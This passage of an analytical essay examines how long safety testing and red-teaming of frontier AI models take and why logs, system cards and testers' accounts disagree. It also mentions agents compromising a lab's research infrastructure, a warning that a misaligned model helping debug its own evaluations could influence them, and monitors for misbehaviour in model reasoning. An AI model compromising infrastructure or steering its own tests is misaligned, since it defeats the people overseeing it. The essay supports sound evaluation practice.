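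Timing people also gets more expensive as tasks get longer. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the times for the longest tasks in METR's collection are more often guessed than measured. These guesses and the small number of very long tasks made the estimates for the best models noisier. The estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, with an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval was wide partly because the model could do nearly all the tasks in the test.

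Another method is to have AI models estimate how long the work would take a person. Epoch AI, a research organisation, did this for OpenAI's public Codex repository, which holds the code for its programming agent. For each accepted change, three models estimated how long one experienced engineer would need to reproduce it without AI. On a small but growing share of days, a single contributor's output came to more than 24 hours of human work. The total can exceed 24 hours because it measures how long the work would take without AI, rather than the hours the contributor worked. The estimates cover only the net change, so they leave out approaches the contributor tried and discarded, much as a tester's record might omit a failed run.

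The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that Anthropic weights tasks by human working time when it calculates how much of its AI research Claude leads, and that Claude supplies some of the ratings. Claude's ratings may be quite good, but someone would have to time people on a sample of the tasks to find out.

The 2025 trial partly tests how well people estimate the time a task will take. Before the coin toss, the developers estimated how long each task would take them without AI, which is in effect a human-time equivalent. On the tasks they then did without AI, those estimates correlated with the recorded times at 0.59. So experts could tell long tasks from short ones fairly well, in projects they knew and for tasks of about two hours. The correlation doesn't show whether the estimates were too high or too low overall, and an estimate for a week-long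 red-teaming exercise may be much worse.

Estimates of this kind can also differ widely depending on the tasks behind them. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two estimates of the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time. The estimate extrapolated from METR's benchmark was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI found in its own research. Messier work inside the company could explain much of the gap, as could different standards for success. Either way, a lab that based its staffing on benchmark results could greatly overestimate how much testing an agent can finish alone.

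In the November report, OpenAI also classified its researchers' contributions and counted them in workweeks. By that count, safety and alignment work grew by 77% between January and September. According to EconoTimes, OpenAI described the tally as a proxy for where researchers directed their effort, not a full count of time worked. It therefore doesn't show how long a particular evaluation took, or whether the people who ran it remember its length correctly.

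### Logging a test that agents helped to run

The Rundown AI reports that by October, each OpenAI researcher's agents ran for an average of about 46 hours a day, or 5.7 eight-hour workdays, and that more than two thirds of researchers averaged a daily peak of at least four agents running at once. Some of this time may well be safety work. A log designed for people working on one thing at a time can't record these hours without some decisions about what to count.

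Suppose a tester has three sets of tests to run and gives each to a separate agent. Starting at 9:00, she prepares the sets one after another, spending 20 minutes on each. Each agent starts as soon as its set is ready and runs for three hours. She checks the results in the order they arrive, spending 40 minutes on each, and finishes at 14:20.

| What the log counts | Time |
|---|---|
| The tester's own work | 3 hours |
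| First start to last finish | 5 hours 20 minutes |
| Agents' running time | 9 hours |
| Start to finish of each set, added together | 13 hours |
| Human-time equivalent, at an estimated 8 hours a set | 24 hours |

Each figure is a correct count of something different. The tester's three hours are effort, and the five hours and twenty minutes are active testing time. The 13 hours count overlapping periods more than once, which can easily happen when someone adds up a spreadsheet that lists a start and end time for each set. If asked how long the first set took, she could truthfully say one hour or four. She had more than two hours free while the agents ran, and if she spent them on another project, her memory of the day may not help much in separating the two.

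Software can record when each agent started and stopped, and the tester can note when she begins and ends her own work on each set, so most of the log need not depend on memory. The log should have separate columns for agent time and tester time, since the agents' running time helps to estimate computing cost but not how many staff to assign.

A human-time equivalent belongs in the log only if the log also records who or what made the estimate. It can show that one round got more done than the last, but it's a poor basis for a schedule. Three sets estimated at 24 hours of human work took one person less than a day. A planner who used the 24-hour figure would allow far too much time, and one who counted only the tester's three hours would allow too little, because the results weren't ready until the agents had finished.

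Time spent checking needs its own entry, since agents can produce results faster than people can verify them. In October, OpenAI published a collection of mathematical results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, and it made further fixes later in the month. In an evaluation, too, staff could still be finding errors days after the agents finish. In OpenAI's September report, more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks had needed at least one human intervention. If testers do not log these interventions, a round that relied on them will look as though the agents ran it alone.

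The log should also record which agents the team used and what they could access, because the same help may not be available in the next round. In July, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, OpenAI temporarily shut down a service it used for training and restored it with tighter restrictions. Teams had to rearrange their work. If a planner copies the staff hours from an evaluation done before such a change, testers could have to do the agents' share of the work by hand in the same number of days.

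## What software project records show, and how past timelines are rebuilt

Software companies have recorded planned and actual work for decades, often on projects that resemble a safety evaluation in that specialists write code, some of it fails, and somebody changes the plan halfway through. Much of the research on these projects comes from Simula, a Norwegian laboratory where Magne Jørgensen and others have studied why the work takes longer than planned. The results give a good idea of how large planning errors tend to be, but are less informative about whether faulty memories or records cause them.

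### How far software projects overrun

*A Review of Surveys on Software Effort Estimation* (Moløkken and Jørgensen, 2003) compared ten surveys from six countries. It found that 60% to 80% of projects went over budget or finished late, and that the average overrun in cost or effort was probably 30% to 40%. The oldest survey covered 72 projects that lasted 10.5 months on average. Their costs ran over by 34%, but their schedules by only 22%.

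These figures are rough because none of the surveys used a random sample, and the managers who answered may have played down their overruns. Later research gives similar numbers, though. *A survey on software estimation in the Norwegian industry* is based on interviews with senior managers at 18 companies and the managers of 52 projects. The average effort overrun was 41%, and managers tended to overrate the accuracy of their company's estimates. Jørgensen (2014), in *What We Do and Don't Know about Software Development Effort Estimation*, put the average at about 30%, with little change since the 1980s.

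Projects can overrun even when everyone remembers earlier projects accurately, so overruns alone don't show that people misremember those projects by about 30%.

One cause of overruns is competition between bidders. If five firms estimate the same job honestly, some too high and some too low, a client who picks the cheapest bid will probably pick an underestimate, and the project will overrun. Jørgensen found that underestimation was particularly common where firms competed on price. In-house projects showed no such tendency, and some may even have come in under their estimates. Competition matters less for a lab testing its own model, since it takes no bids, unless the lab chooses outside testers by who promises the quickest result.

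Another cause, according to Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen, is that delays have no upper limit. A task expected to take two hours can run six hours over, but it can't finish more than two hours early. Suppose four out of five rounds of testing take ten days each, and the fifth takes 25 because something breaks. A planner who correctly remembers that a round usually takes ten days, and books ten for each, will book 50 days for 65 days of work, a 30% overrun without any error of memory.

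Overruns also vary with project size. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found no general tendency to underestimate small software tasks, but projects of at least 100 working hours overran by a median of about 20%. The testers in the invented cyberattack evaluation worked 392 hours, which puts it among the larger projects. How a team organises its work may also affect overruns. In *A Comparison of Software Project Overruns*, Moløkken-Østvold and Jørgensen (2005) found smaller effort overruns in projects that used flexible methods, such as building software in increments, than in those that followed a fixed sequence of phases.

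### What estimators know about earlier projects

Most estimators compare a new project with old ones, but few look up how long the old ones took. *A Review of Studies on Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort* (Jørgensen, 2004) describes a study of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory in which 83% of estimators relied mainly on informal comparison with past work, while only 4% based their judgment on documented projects. The gap was smaller in one of the ten surveys from the 2003 review, in which 112 software managers and other professionals scored influences on their estimates out of five. Personal memory of similar projects averaged 3.77, and documented facts about them averaged 3.41.

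Companies also seldom check estimators' track records. Jørgensen asked 18 experienced project leaders how they chose their estimators. All looked for technical experience, but only four considered how accurate a person's earlier estimates had been.

Companies that relied more on personal memory had larger cost overruns, according to research by Lederer and Prasad that Jørgensen cites. This correlation fits the memory-bias account, but disorganisation might well cause both poor records and overruns.

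People can also remember work as taking more effort than it did. In 2000, Jørgensen and Sjøberg, in *The Importance of NOT Learning from Experience*, described software managers who thought their maintenance groups spent much more effort on correcting faults than the groups did. Faults probably get more of a manager's attention than other maintenance, which makes them easier to recall. A lab manager might overestimate the days a team spent on one alarming result and forget a week spent checking data.

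### Which plan to compare with

Researchers usually express an overrun as a percentage of the planned work:

overrun = (actual − planned) / planned

However, a project may have several plans, and the answer depends on which one goes into the formula. Grimstad, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold (2005), in *Software effort estimation terminology*, argue that imprecise terms make results about accuracy hard to interpret. Jørgensen notes in the 2004 review that companies often fail to distinguish between a bid, a plan and an estimate of the most likely effort, although a bid has to win the job and an estimate only has to be realistic.

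Suppose a team estimates 200 hours for an evaluation with three sets of tests. The lab then asks for a fourth set and approves a plan of 260 hours. In the last week the team realises it is running late and raises the plan to 300. It finishes after 312 hours.

| Plan used as the baseline | Planned hours | Overrun |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate | 200 | 56% |
| Plan approved with the fourth set | 260 | 20% |
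| Plan revised in the last week | 300 | 4% |

All of these percentages are correct. The 4% mostly shows that people can predict the end of a project a few days beforehand. The 56% includes time spent on tests that nobody had requested when the team made its estimate, so it overstates the team's error. If a log shows that the fourth set took 50 hours, then the original three took 262, or 31% more than the first estimate. The 31% is probably the fairest measure of how well the team estimated, but nobody can calculate it unless the testers logged their hours separately for each set.

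People can get confused even when they agree on the baseline. In 1994 the Standish Group, a consultancy, published a famous report on failing software projects. *How Large Are Software Cost Overruns?*, by Jørgensen and Moløkken, gives the report's average cost overrun as 189%, but their 2003 review gives it as 89%. Perhaps the average project cost 189% of its estimate, which would be an overrun of 89%. Both figures are far above those in other surveys, and the two researchers doubt that the report is valid. According to the 2003 review, respondents apparently had to register projects that finished ahead of plan as having "less than 20% overrun", and Standish would not explain how it chose its sample.

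### Time sheets, tickets and commits

Any calculation of an overrun assumes that the recorded hours are correct. A developer who fills in a time sheet on Friday has to remember what they did on Monday. If the company expects forty hours a week, the entries will probably add up to forty, and the developer may log an hour spent helping another team under whichever project comes first on the form.

Many companies also track work with tickets, which are entries that someone opens when a task begins and closes when it ends. People often close them late. Suppose a team opens three tickets on Monday morning and finishes one task that evening, one on Wednesday evening and one on Thursday evening. If someone closes all three tickets on Friday evening, the system will show three tasks of five days each, or 15 days in total, when the true durations add up to eight.

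Commits, the saved changes in a code repository, have more exact times, but these show when a developer saved the work rather than when it began. Commits don't record meetings or failed attempts that the developer deleted before saving. They are a particularly poor record of red-teaming, because someone can spend two days trying to get a model to misbehave without changing any code.

The usual size of these errors is hard to estimate because researchers seem to have rarely measured them. METR's 2025 check against screen recordings is an exception. Labs have no standard correction to apply to old time sheets.

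Records of why a project ran late need even more caution. In *Reasons for Software Effort Estimation Error*, Jørgensen and Moløkken-Østvold studied one company through interviews, written reports on 68 completed projects and a statistical analysis of the same projects. The reasons for estimation errors varied with the research method and with the role of the person giving them.

Even accurate records can lead to the wrong lesson. Jørgensen and Sjøberg imagine a project leader who remembers that 10 out of 12 late projects began with incomplete specifications, and blames the specifications. But five of the leader's six on-time projects also began with incomplete specifications, so two thirds of the projects ran late whether the specification was complete or not. A lab that reviews only its delayed evaluations could wrongly blame late checkpoints, for example, in the same way.

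### Building an evidence-based timeline

A team without a good log can often reconstruct a project from records it left in other systems. Bjarnason and Regnell (2012), in *Evidence-Based Timelines for Agile Project Retrospectives*, proposed doing this with an evidence-based timeline, a project history that someone builds from time-stamped records before asking the participants what they remember. They developed the method with a telecommunications company of about 4,000 people. The company's software features took between nine weeks and two years from first request to customer acceptance and passed through several teams, so people had often moved on to other work by the end.

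The method has five steps:

1. The organiser chooses a goal. The telecommunications company wanted to know how communication and decisions affected the time a feature took.
2. The organiser decides which aspects of the project to show. The company picked six: the project's current phase, decisions, business value, cost and planning, documents such as test cases, and who held which role.
3. Someone extracts dated entries for each aspect from planning databases, code repositories, wikis and other systems.
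4. They draw the entries along a shared time axis, with a separate lane for most aspects, so that events from different systems line up.
5. The participants meet around the timeline, correct it and add what is missing.

The lanes help reveal pauses. In Bjarnason and Regnell's example, the company discovered that a feature would affect another one, so it rejected the first feature for the next release and took away its developers. Later someone identified another interested party, the feature's priority rose and work started again. Anyone who had only the first and last dates would count the pause as development time.

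The first trial covered three finished projects, lasting 13, 14 and 28 months, at the same company. *Evidence-Based Timelines for Project Retrospectives* (Bjarnason, Berntsson Svensson and Regnell, 2012) reports that each timeline took five to nine hours to prepare, plus about an hour to print and put on the wall. Of the 15 participants who returned a questionnaire, 13 said the timeline helped them fairly much or very much to remember events. Only six said it helped them that much to agree on what had happened, and most said they learned little that was new.

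This is encouraging but weak evidence that the method corrects memory. The people who designed the method also ran the trial, and they had no comparison group. They asked participants whether the timeline helped them remember, not whether their memories were accurate, so participants might have rated a convincing timeline with wrong dates just as highly. The researchers acknowledge that the underlying systems may contain too little or incorrect data.

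*Variations on the Evidence-Based Timeline Retrospective Method* (Bjarnason, Hess and colleagues, 2013) describes a second case, in which five members of a German research project used a simpler timeline made of cards on flip-chart paper. The members rated it lower as a memory aid than the telecommunications staff had rated theirs. But their meeting lasted four hours instead of about 75 minutes, the moderator belonged to the project, and two of the participants had gathered the evidence themselves, so nobody can tell which differences lowered the ratings.

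Bjarnason, Hess and colleagues (*Reflecting on Evidence-Based Timelines*, 2014) concluded after both cases that longer meetings did not produce more insights, and that people found it hard to keep up a constructive discussion for more than an hour. Kashfi, Feldt and colleagues (*Evidence-based Timelines for User eXperience Software Process Improvement Retrospectives*, 2016) later used a timeline to review a decade of changes at one company. They too evaluated it with a questionnaire.

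None of these trials appears to have asked people for dates before showing them the timeline. A lab could do this with almost no extra effort. Each participant would write down when the work started, paused and ended, and the organiser would then put the timeline on the wall. The differences between the two would measure the errors in participants' memories.

### A red-teaming project reconstructed

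Suppose three testers spent part of October trying to make a new model write convincing scam messages. Their manager remembers that the project took "about two weeks", and the lab wants to know how long to allow next time. In this made-up example, 5 October is a Monday.

To find the project's calendar time, access window and active testing time, the organiser collects dated evidence of its preparation, access, testing, scope and reporting.

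| Event | Trace that dates it | What the testers still have to explain |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation starts | First draft of the attack plan, 5 October | Whether a call with a fraud specialist on 1 October counts |
| Access starts | First successful request to the model, 13 October | Nothing, if the log is complete |
| Testing pauses | No requests from 16 to 20 October, and a message about blocked accounts | Whether anyone kept working |
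| Scope changes | An edit that removes voice messages from the plan, 22 October | Whether they ran out of time or thought the tests unnecessary |
| Access ends | The lab closes the accounts, 27 October | Nothing |
| Work ends | The testers email their report, 30 October | Whether they answered questions about it afterwards |

Excluding the call on 1 October, calendar time is 26 days and the access window is 15, counting the first and last days. The testers sent requests on eight working days. In interviews with the organiser, two of them say they spent 16 and 19 October reading the model's earlier answers. This analysis counts as active testing, which brings the total to ten days, so the team lost only one working day to the blocked accounts.

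The manager was right about the access window, but anyone who took "about two weeks" as the length of the whole project would allow little more than half the time it needed.

Relying on one kind of record would have been risky here. The testers' commits run from 14 to 23 October, which suggests a ten-day project, but the testers kept attacking the model after they stopped changing their scripts. Someone opened the project's ticket a week late, on 12 October, and closed it a week late, on 6 November. It gives the correct length of 26 days only because the two delays happened to be equal.

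Effort is harder to reconstruct because no system recorded the testers' hours. In *Guidelines for Evidence-Based Timeline for Project Retrospectives*, a handbook for people who run these meetings, Bjarnason (2012) suggests asking participants to draw how much of their time they spent on the project at each stage. Suppose one tester draws 100% for all 20 working days from 5 to 30 October, another draws 100% from 12 October to the end, and the third draws 50% from 13 to 27 October. At eight hours a day, that makes 160 + 120 + 44 = 324 hours. If the third tester actually worked full time, the total would be 368 hours. The lab should therefore label the figure as an estimate from memory, even though it appears on an evidence-based timeline.

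The interviews are least reliable about why things happened. Now that the testers know their accounts stayed blocked for five days, they may feel that anyone could have predicted it. Jørgensen and Sjøberg note that warning people about hindsight bias is not enough, and recommend asking how events could have turned out differently.

### Forecasting from comparable projects

Once a lab has reliable timelines for several rounds, it can base its next schedule on all of them. This method, called reference class forecasting, is meant to counter the planning fallacy.

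Suppose a lab has records of ten comparable red-teaming rounds, in which active testing took 6, 7, 8, 8, 9, 10, 11, 12, 15 and 24 working days. The median is 9.5 days, so a schedule of that length would have been too short for half the rounds. A 12-day schedule would have been long enough for eight of the ten. The lab can then adjust for known differences, for instance by adding time for an extra set of tests.

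Ranges based on past results are also more realistic than those experts usually give. Jørgensen's 2004 review describes students whose ranges were supposed to contain the actual effort 90% of the time but did so 60% of the time. In several industrial projects, the actual effort for an activity fell between the stated minimum and maximum less than half the time. Telling people how far off their estimates were did little to make later ones more accurate, but it helped them judge how uncertain those estimates were.

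According to Jørgensen's 2014 article, estimates improve when planners have relevant data from similar projects. Jørgensen and Sjøberg found that software maintainers predicted problems in their own upcoming tasks less well than a model that used only how often large and small tasks had run into trouble before. But records don't always help. The 2004 review also describes 14 student projects to develop the same software, in which the teams that used a database of past projects estimated no more accurately than the others. Experiments in which people were told how long their earlier tasks had taken have also had mixed results.

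Relying only on the most similar past project is risky, because if that project went unusually smoothly, the next probably won't. People are also better at finding similar projects than at adjusting for the differences. In a study of 25 students and 19 projects by Walkerden and Jeffery, estimates were most accurate when people chose the comparison and then adjusted for size with a simple formula. A list of durations alone may not be enough to judge similarity. *The Importance of NOT Learning from Experience* reports that one of its two authors tried to learn from project reports at a large Norwegian company and found them useless for other projects, because they left out too much context.

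The method fails if the recorded durations are wrong. Suppose each of the ten rounds included three days of failed runs that nobody recorded, so the archive shows 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 12 and 21 days. A planner who wanted enough time for eight rounds out of ten would schedule nine days, but only five of the rounds would actually have fit within that time.

A larger archive would not solve this. Random errors tend to cancel out in an average, but an omission that affects every record shifts the whole forecast. If the lab also leaves abandoned rounds out of the archive, it loses some of its evidence of long delays.

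Leaving preparation out of a timeline can be harmless, but leaving out failed runs is a problem because the next team will need time for failed runs of its own. Failed runs usually leave requests in the access log, so reconstructing even two or three of the ten rounds from the log could show whether the archive omits them.

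## What system cards and testers say about the length of testing

Outsiders can't see a lab's access logs, so they rely on system cards, outside testers' reports and what testers tell journalists to find out how long testing took. These accounts sometimes give different lengths for the same evaluation.

### Published testing periods

*Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, by miclchen, is the broadest collection of published figures. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results. Some dates may still be wrong, so entries credited to miclchen in the table below are less certain than the rest. The other entries come from the organisations involved, in OpenAI's 2025 system cards for o3 and o4-mini and for GPT-5, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6, and METR's posts on its work on GPT-4.5, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6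 Sol.

In the table, CAISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the American counterpart of UK AISI, and SecureBio is an organisation that tests models for biological risks. The numbers of days in brackets include both the first day and the last.

| Model and release | Tester | Dates or length | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | Outside experts | From August 2022, about seven months | Start of recruitment to release | miclchen |
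| Gemini 1.5 Pro, February 2024 | Outside groups | "A number of weeks" | Access | miclchen |
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Red-teamers | Early March to late June | Access, partly after release | miclchen |
| o1-mini, September 2024 | METR | 28 August to 9 September (13 days) | First access to end of testing | miclchen |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 3 to 9 September (7 days) | First access to end of testing | miclchen |
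| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | One week | Most of the work | miclchen |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | One week | First access to release | METR |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days | "Work" | OpenAI |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks | "Work" | miclchen |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks | "Work" | OpenAI |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Two red-teaming groups | Two weeks | One assessment | OpenAI |
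| GPT-5, August 2025 | Microsoft | "Several weeks" | Red-teaming | OpenAI |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 22 to 29 September (8 days) | First access to release | miclchen |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 4 to 14 November (11 days) | First access to draft report | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days from 13 November | Testing | miclchen |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week | Access window | miclchen |
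| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Testing | Anthropic |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week | Red-teaming window | Anthropic |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 2 to 9 April (8 days) | Testing | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR | None given | – | METR |

Many of these rows can't be compared directly. The seven months for GPT-4 start when OpenAI began looking for testers, and some testers may have joined much later. The GPT-4o period runs about six weeks past the model's release on 13 May, so only about ten weeks of it came before release. Individual red-teamers may not have had access for all ten weeks.

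The difference between how long testers have a model and how long they spend testing it is clearest for Claude Opus 4.5. CAISI had the model for a week, which according to miclchen included at least two or three days of red-teaming.

The table also covers only part of the testing. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists twelve evaluations that METR carried out with developers between March 2023 and September 2026, and the table has lengths for six of them. The date the list gives for each report is a poor guide to when the testing happened. For example, METR's report on GPT-4o is dated 7 August 2024, 86 days after OpenAI released the model.

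### One evaluation, several lengths

METR's evaluation of o3 took 15 days according to OpenAI and three weeks according to METR, as quoted by miclchen. The simplest explanation is that OpenAI counted working days, since three weeks contain 15 of them. But OpenAI didn't say whether it meant working or calendar days, and 15 calendar days would be 29% shorter than three weeks. That gap is larger than the average memory error of the students who folded nine paper rabbits, so a reader who didn't check the units could easily mistake it for a memory error.

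The accounts of METR's GPT-5 testing agree on how long the work took but don't establish how long METR had access. According to miclchen, METR first had access on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. Counting both end dates, the period from first access to preliminary results was 23 days, which fits the three weeks given in OpenAI's system card, and the period from first access to release was 29 days. It is unclear whether METR still had access in the week before release.

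The choice of end date could determine whether testers had enough time under EU guidance, under which 20 business days are appropriate for most evaluations. The 29 days contain 21 weekdays, while the 23 days contain only 17.

Two outside groups spent two weeks testing GPT-5 for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. They reported 47 findings, of which 10 turned out to be notable, and OpenAI changed some safeguards before release. SecureBio tested one version labelled 13 July and another, with refusals removed, labelled 26 July. If the labels show when OpenAI produced those versions, SecureBio had the second for at most 13 days before release.

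OpenAI also published the number of hours spent on testing, which labs seldom do. More than 400 outside testers and experts spent over 5,000 hours red-teaming GPT-5, or about 12.5 hours each. This is far more than the 392 hours in the invented cyberattack evaluation, but the total doesn't show how long the testing took from start to finish. It could have taken two days if everyone started together, or two months if OpenAI ran one campaign after another.

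The most detailed public record is METR's log of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a programming model. METR received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025. The next day it gained access to a version that showed the model's reasoning, and sent OpenAI questions about how the company had trained and used the model. A new checkpoint arrived on 7 November. OpenAI answered the most important questions on 10 November and said on 11 November that the newer checkpoint was the final one.

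On 12 November METR learned that a bug might have affected this checkpoint and that it should ideally rerun its evaluations. It shared a preliminary report with OpenAI two days later. Except where the report refers to an early checkpoint, its results were obtained after the warning.

METR described the evaluation as taking two weeks. Its log supports several other answers:

| Counting from | Until | Days |
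|---|---|---|
| First access, 4 November | Published report, 19 November | 16 |
| First access, 4 November | Preliminary report, 14 November | 11 |
| Arrival of the final checkpoint, 7 November | Preliminary report, 14 November | 8 |
| Warning about the bug, 12 November | Preliminary report, 14 November | 3 |

"Two weeks" describes the first period fairly but overstates the second. METR had only the last three days to collect the main results for its preliminary report, although it may have added more before publishing. A planner would need both figures to see that the team had to restart its main measurements near the end, after gaining practice on the earlier runs.

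METR published this log under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for the post, so confidentiality evidently doesn't rule out publishing dates. Seven months later, under a similar arrangement, METR published a post describing its access to GPT-5.6 Sol. It had the final checkpoint, a version it called "railfree", the model's raw reasoning, and OpenAI's guide to setting up its programming agent. METR did not say in the post when it received any of these or how long it had them.

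### What testers have told journalists

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut the time it allowed for safety testing. TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) summarises the accounts of eight people, a mix of OpenAI staff and outside testers, who said they had "just days" for evaluations that would normally take several months. A person testing o3 called the change "reckless". Testers had been given six months for GPT-4, and some of its concerning capabilities came to light only after two months.

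Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had "a good balance" between speed and thoroughness. According to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, OpenAI also pointed to its automated tools and its testing of "near final" models. Automation could well allow more testing in fewer days, so this defence is reasonable. But OpenAI did not dispute, in the replies the two outlets reported, that testers had only days.

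Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) also repeated the claim. Because all three articles draw on the same newspaper report, they count as one piece of evidence.

The testers' account of six months of testing for GPT-4 is consistent with its system card. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022 and released the model the following March, so an expert who joined in September could have had six months, while one who joined in November would have had about four. The recruitment date doesn't establish how long most testers had.

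TechBriefly's report that testers had under a week with o3 is harder to match with the documents. OpenAI released the model on 16 April, so METR's 15 days of testing must have begun by 2 April, or earlier if they were working days. METR had therefore been testing for at least nine days when Semafor covered the story on 11 April.

METR may have had more time than other testers. OpenAI also gave early access to Apollo Research and to the American and British institutes, but did not publish how long each had. OpenAI gave outside assessors both early checkpoints and a final candidate for release, so another possibility is that the people who complained were counting from when the final candidate arrived.

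The system card supports another of the testers' complaints, that they sometimes had to evaluate less advanced versions than the public would receive. METR's work on o3 used "earlier checkpoints". City AM's report that OpenAI no longer tested rigorously for biological weapons risks is harder to judge. OpenAI did assess o3's biological and chemical capabilities before release and concluded they were below its threshold for high risk, but neither an anonymous complaint nor a published score can establish how rigorous those tests were.

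Whether evaluations "normally" take several months is also debatable. UK AISI put a light, automated set of tests at one to two weeks from end to end. Months are more plausible for open-ended red-teaming or for work that includes designing new tests. A tester who spent half a year exploring GPT-4 and then a week running prepared tests on o3 certainly had less time for the second job, but it was also a different kind of work.

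The testers' memories may be as unreliable as anyone else's. They spoke to the newspaper more than two years after most of the work on GPT-4, and nobody has published their access dates for comparison. People tend to remember short tasks as taking less time than they did. If the same is true of months of work, testing of GPT-4 lasted longer than the testers said, and the reduction in testing time was larger. But the testers were also complaining, and they may have thought of GPT-4 because it was the most striking contrast available. Testers who had plenty of time for o3 had little reason to contact a journalist.

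Four months later, however, Beth Barnes, METR's chief executive, said in Transformer's *GPT-5 is no slowdown* that increased access had allowed a more meaningful evaluation of GPT-5 than of past models. "Access" may refer to more than time, because METR could also read some of the model's reasoning and received background information from OpenAI. Still, her account is hard to reconcile with a steady decline in what OpenAI allowed testers to do.

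In July 2026, some testers again complained about time, saying in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that they were getting far less than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Researchers also often had to share a single connection to the model with other testers. They quickly reached its limit on requests, so they couldn't run large evaluations before release.

A limit like this can make an access period effectively shorter than it looks. Suppose an evaluation needs 4,000 runs and the connection allows 1,000 a day. A team finishes in four days if it has the connection to itself, but needs 16 if it shares the connection equally with three other teams, so a week of access would cover less than half the runs. A table of testing periods would list "one week" in both cases.

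Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that labs give access voluntarily, so testers have to "stay on their good side". Chan blamed this dependence for the short testing windows and limited access. It might also affect the public record, because testers who want to be invited back may play down a lack of time when they publish under their own names. Those who speak anonymously can complain more freely.

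The article includes no lab's reply to the complaint about time. The documents from earlier in 2026 record testing periods of three working days for UK AISI in February and eight days for SecureBio in April. It is less clear whether these replaced longer periods, since UK AISI had at most eight days with Claude Sonnet 4.5 the previous September. miclchen quotes Anthropic as calling that arrangement "fairly short notice".

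### Where system cards fall short as records

A short external evaluation may be a small part of the total testing. Anthropic's own staff tested several versions of Claude Opus 4.6 during training, as they did with Claude Opus 5. They combined the highest scores from any version into the final assessment of the model's capabilities, and a separate team then criticised the findings. UK AISI's three working days are therefore very weak evidence of how long Anthropic itself spent on testing. Anthropic's description of its release decision covers these stages but gives no dates for them.

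Anthropic disclosed that its staff used Claude Opus 4.6 extensively "under time pressure" to debug its evaluation software, analyse the results and fix problems. Anthropic warned that a misaligned model could use such a role to influence the tests meant to measure it, but didn't think the risk was significant in this case. The company expected the problem to grow if development schedules stayed compressed, because staff might accept code changes they didn't fully understand.

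This is some of the best evidence that internal testing can be rushed, since a company has little to gain from admitting it. But Anthropic did not publish how much testing time its staff had planned for or how much they got.

The card gives more exact times for participants in experiments. In one trial, biologists had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new laboratory methods, some with the model's help and some without. These figures cover both effort and calendar time, but only for the participants. They leave out the time Anthropic needed to recruit them, prepare the task and have experts grade the reports.

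Those experiments also illustrate why a changed schedule should be on record. In another trial, experts with access to a model wrote a protocol for reconstructing a virus. The time they had differed from one model to the next:

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |

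Scores rise and failures fall as the time allowed increases. Anthropic acknowledged that differences in trial conditions might explain some of the results. A reader who didn't know the trial dates would probably conclude that Claude Opus 4.6 was less helpful for this task than its predecessor. But its trial was a day shorter, so it is hard to separate the effect of the model from the effect of having less time.

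Some results in a system card come from earlier testing. OpenAI did not retest GPT-5's automated monitors for biological threats, because it had already tested the same monitors for ChatGPT agent, an earlier product. It reprinted those results in the GPT-5 card. This may have been a sensible use of time, but anyone estimating how long it takes to test such safeguards would need the dates of the earlier work.

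Labs also change their cards after publication. Anthropic's changelog for Claude Opus 4.6 lists edits on 6 and 10 February 2026, within days of the release. Most were minor, such as correcting a benchmark score from 70.7% to 70.6%. One changed how the card described a promise to write reports on sabotage risk. The promise now covered future "frontier models" instead of all future models above a certain capability. Anthropic says this edit made the card match the original commitment.

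OpenAI made a bigger change to its GPT-5 card on 24 April 2026, more than eight months after the release, when it added a section on whether a monitor could detect misbehaviour from the model's written reasoning. The section gives the date it was added. Without that date, readers might assume that OpenAI had run these tests before release, and a planner might conclude that the original testing period had been long enough to include them.

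### Whether testing has become shorter

Testing periods in the table seem to shrink over time. Those for GPT-4 and GPT-4o lasted months, while almost all those from September 2024 onwards lasted between three working days and three weeks. However, the early entries cover entire red-teaming programmes, and most of the later ones cover only one organisation's work. OpenAI's red-teaming of GPT-5 may also have lasted longer than METR's three weeks, since more than 400 people contributed to it.

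Comparing the same tester over time is fairer. METR had 7 days with o1-preview and 13 with o1-mini in September 2024, and a week with GPT-4.5 the following February. It spent at least 15 days on o3 in April 2025 and three weeks on GPT-5 in August. In November, it sent its draft on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max after 11 days. Its time with OpenAI's models grew over most of a year and then fell. The fall may partly reflect the model, which METR judged to be a low-risk, incremental improvement on GPT-5.

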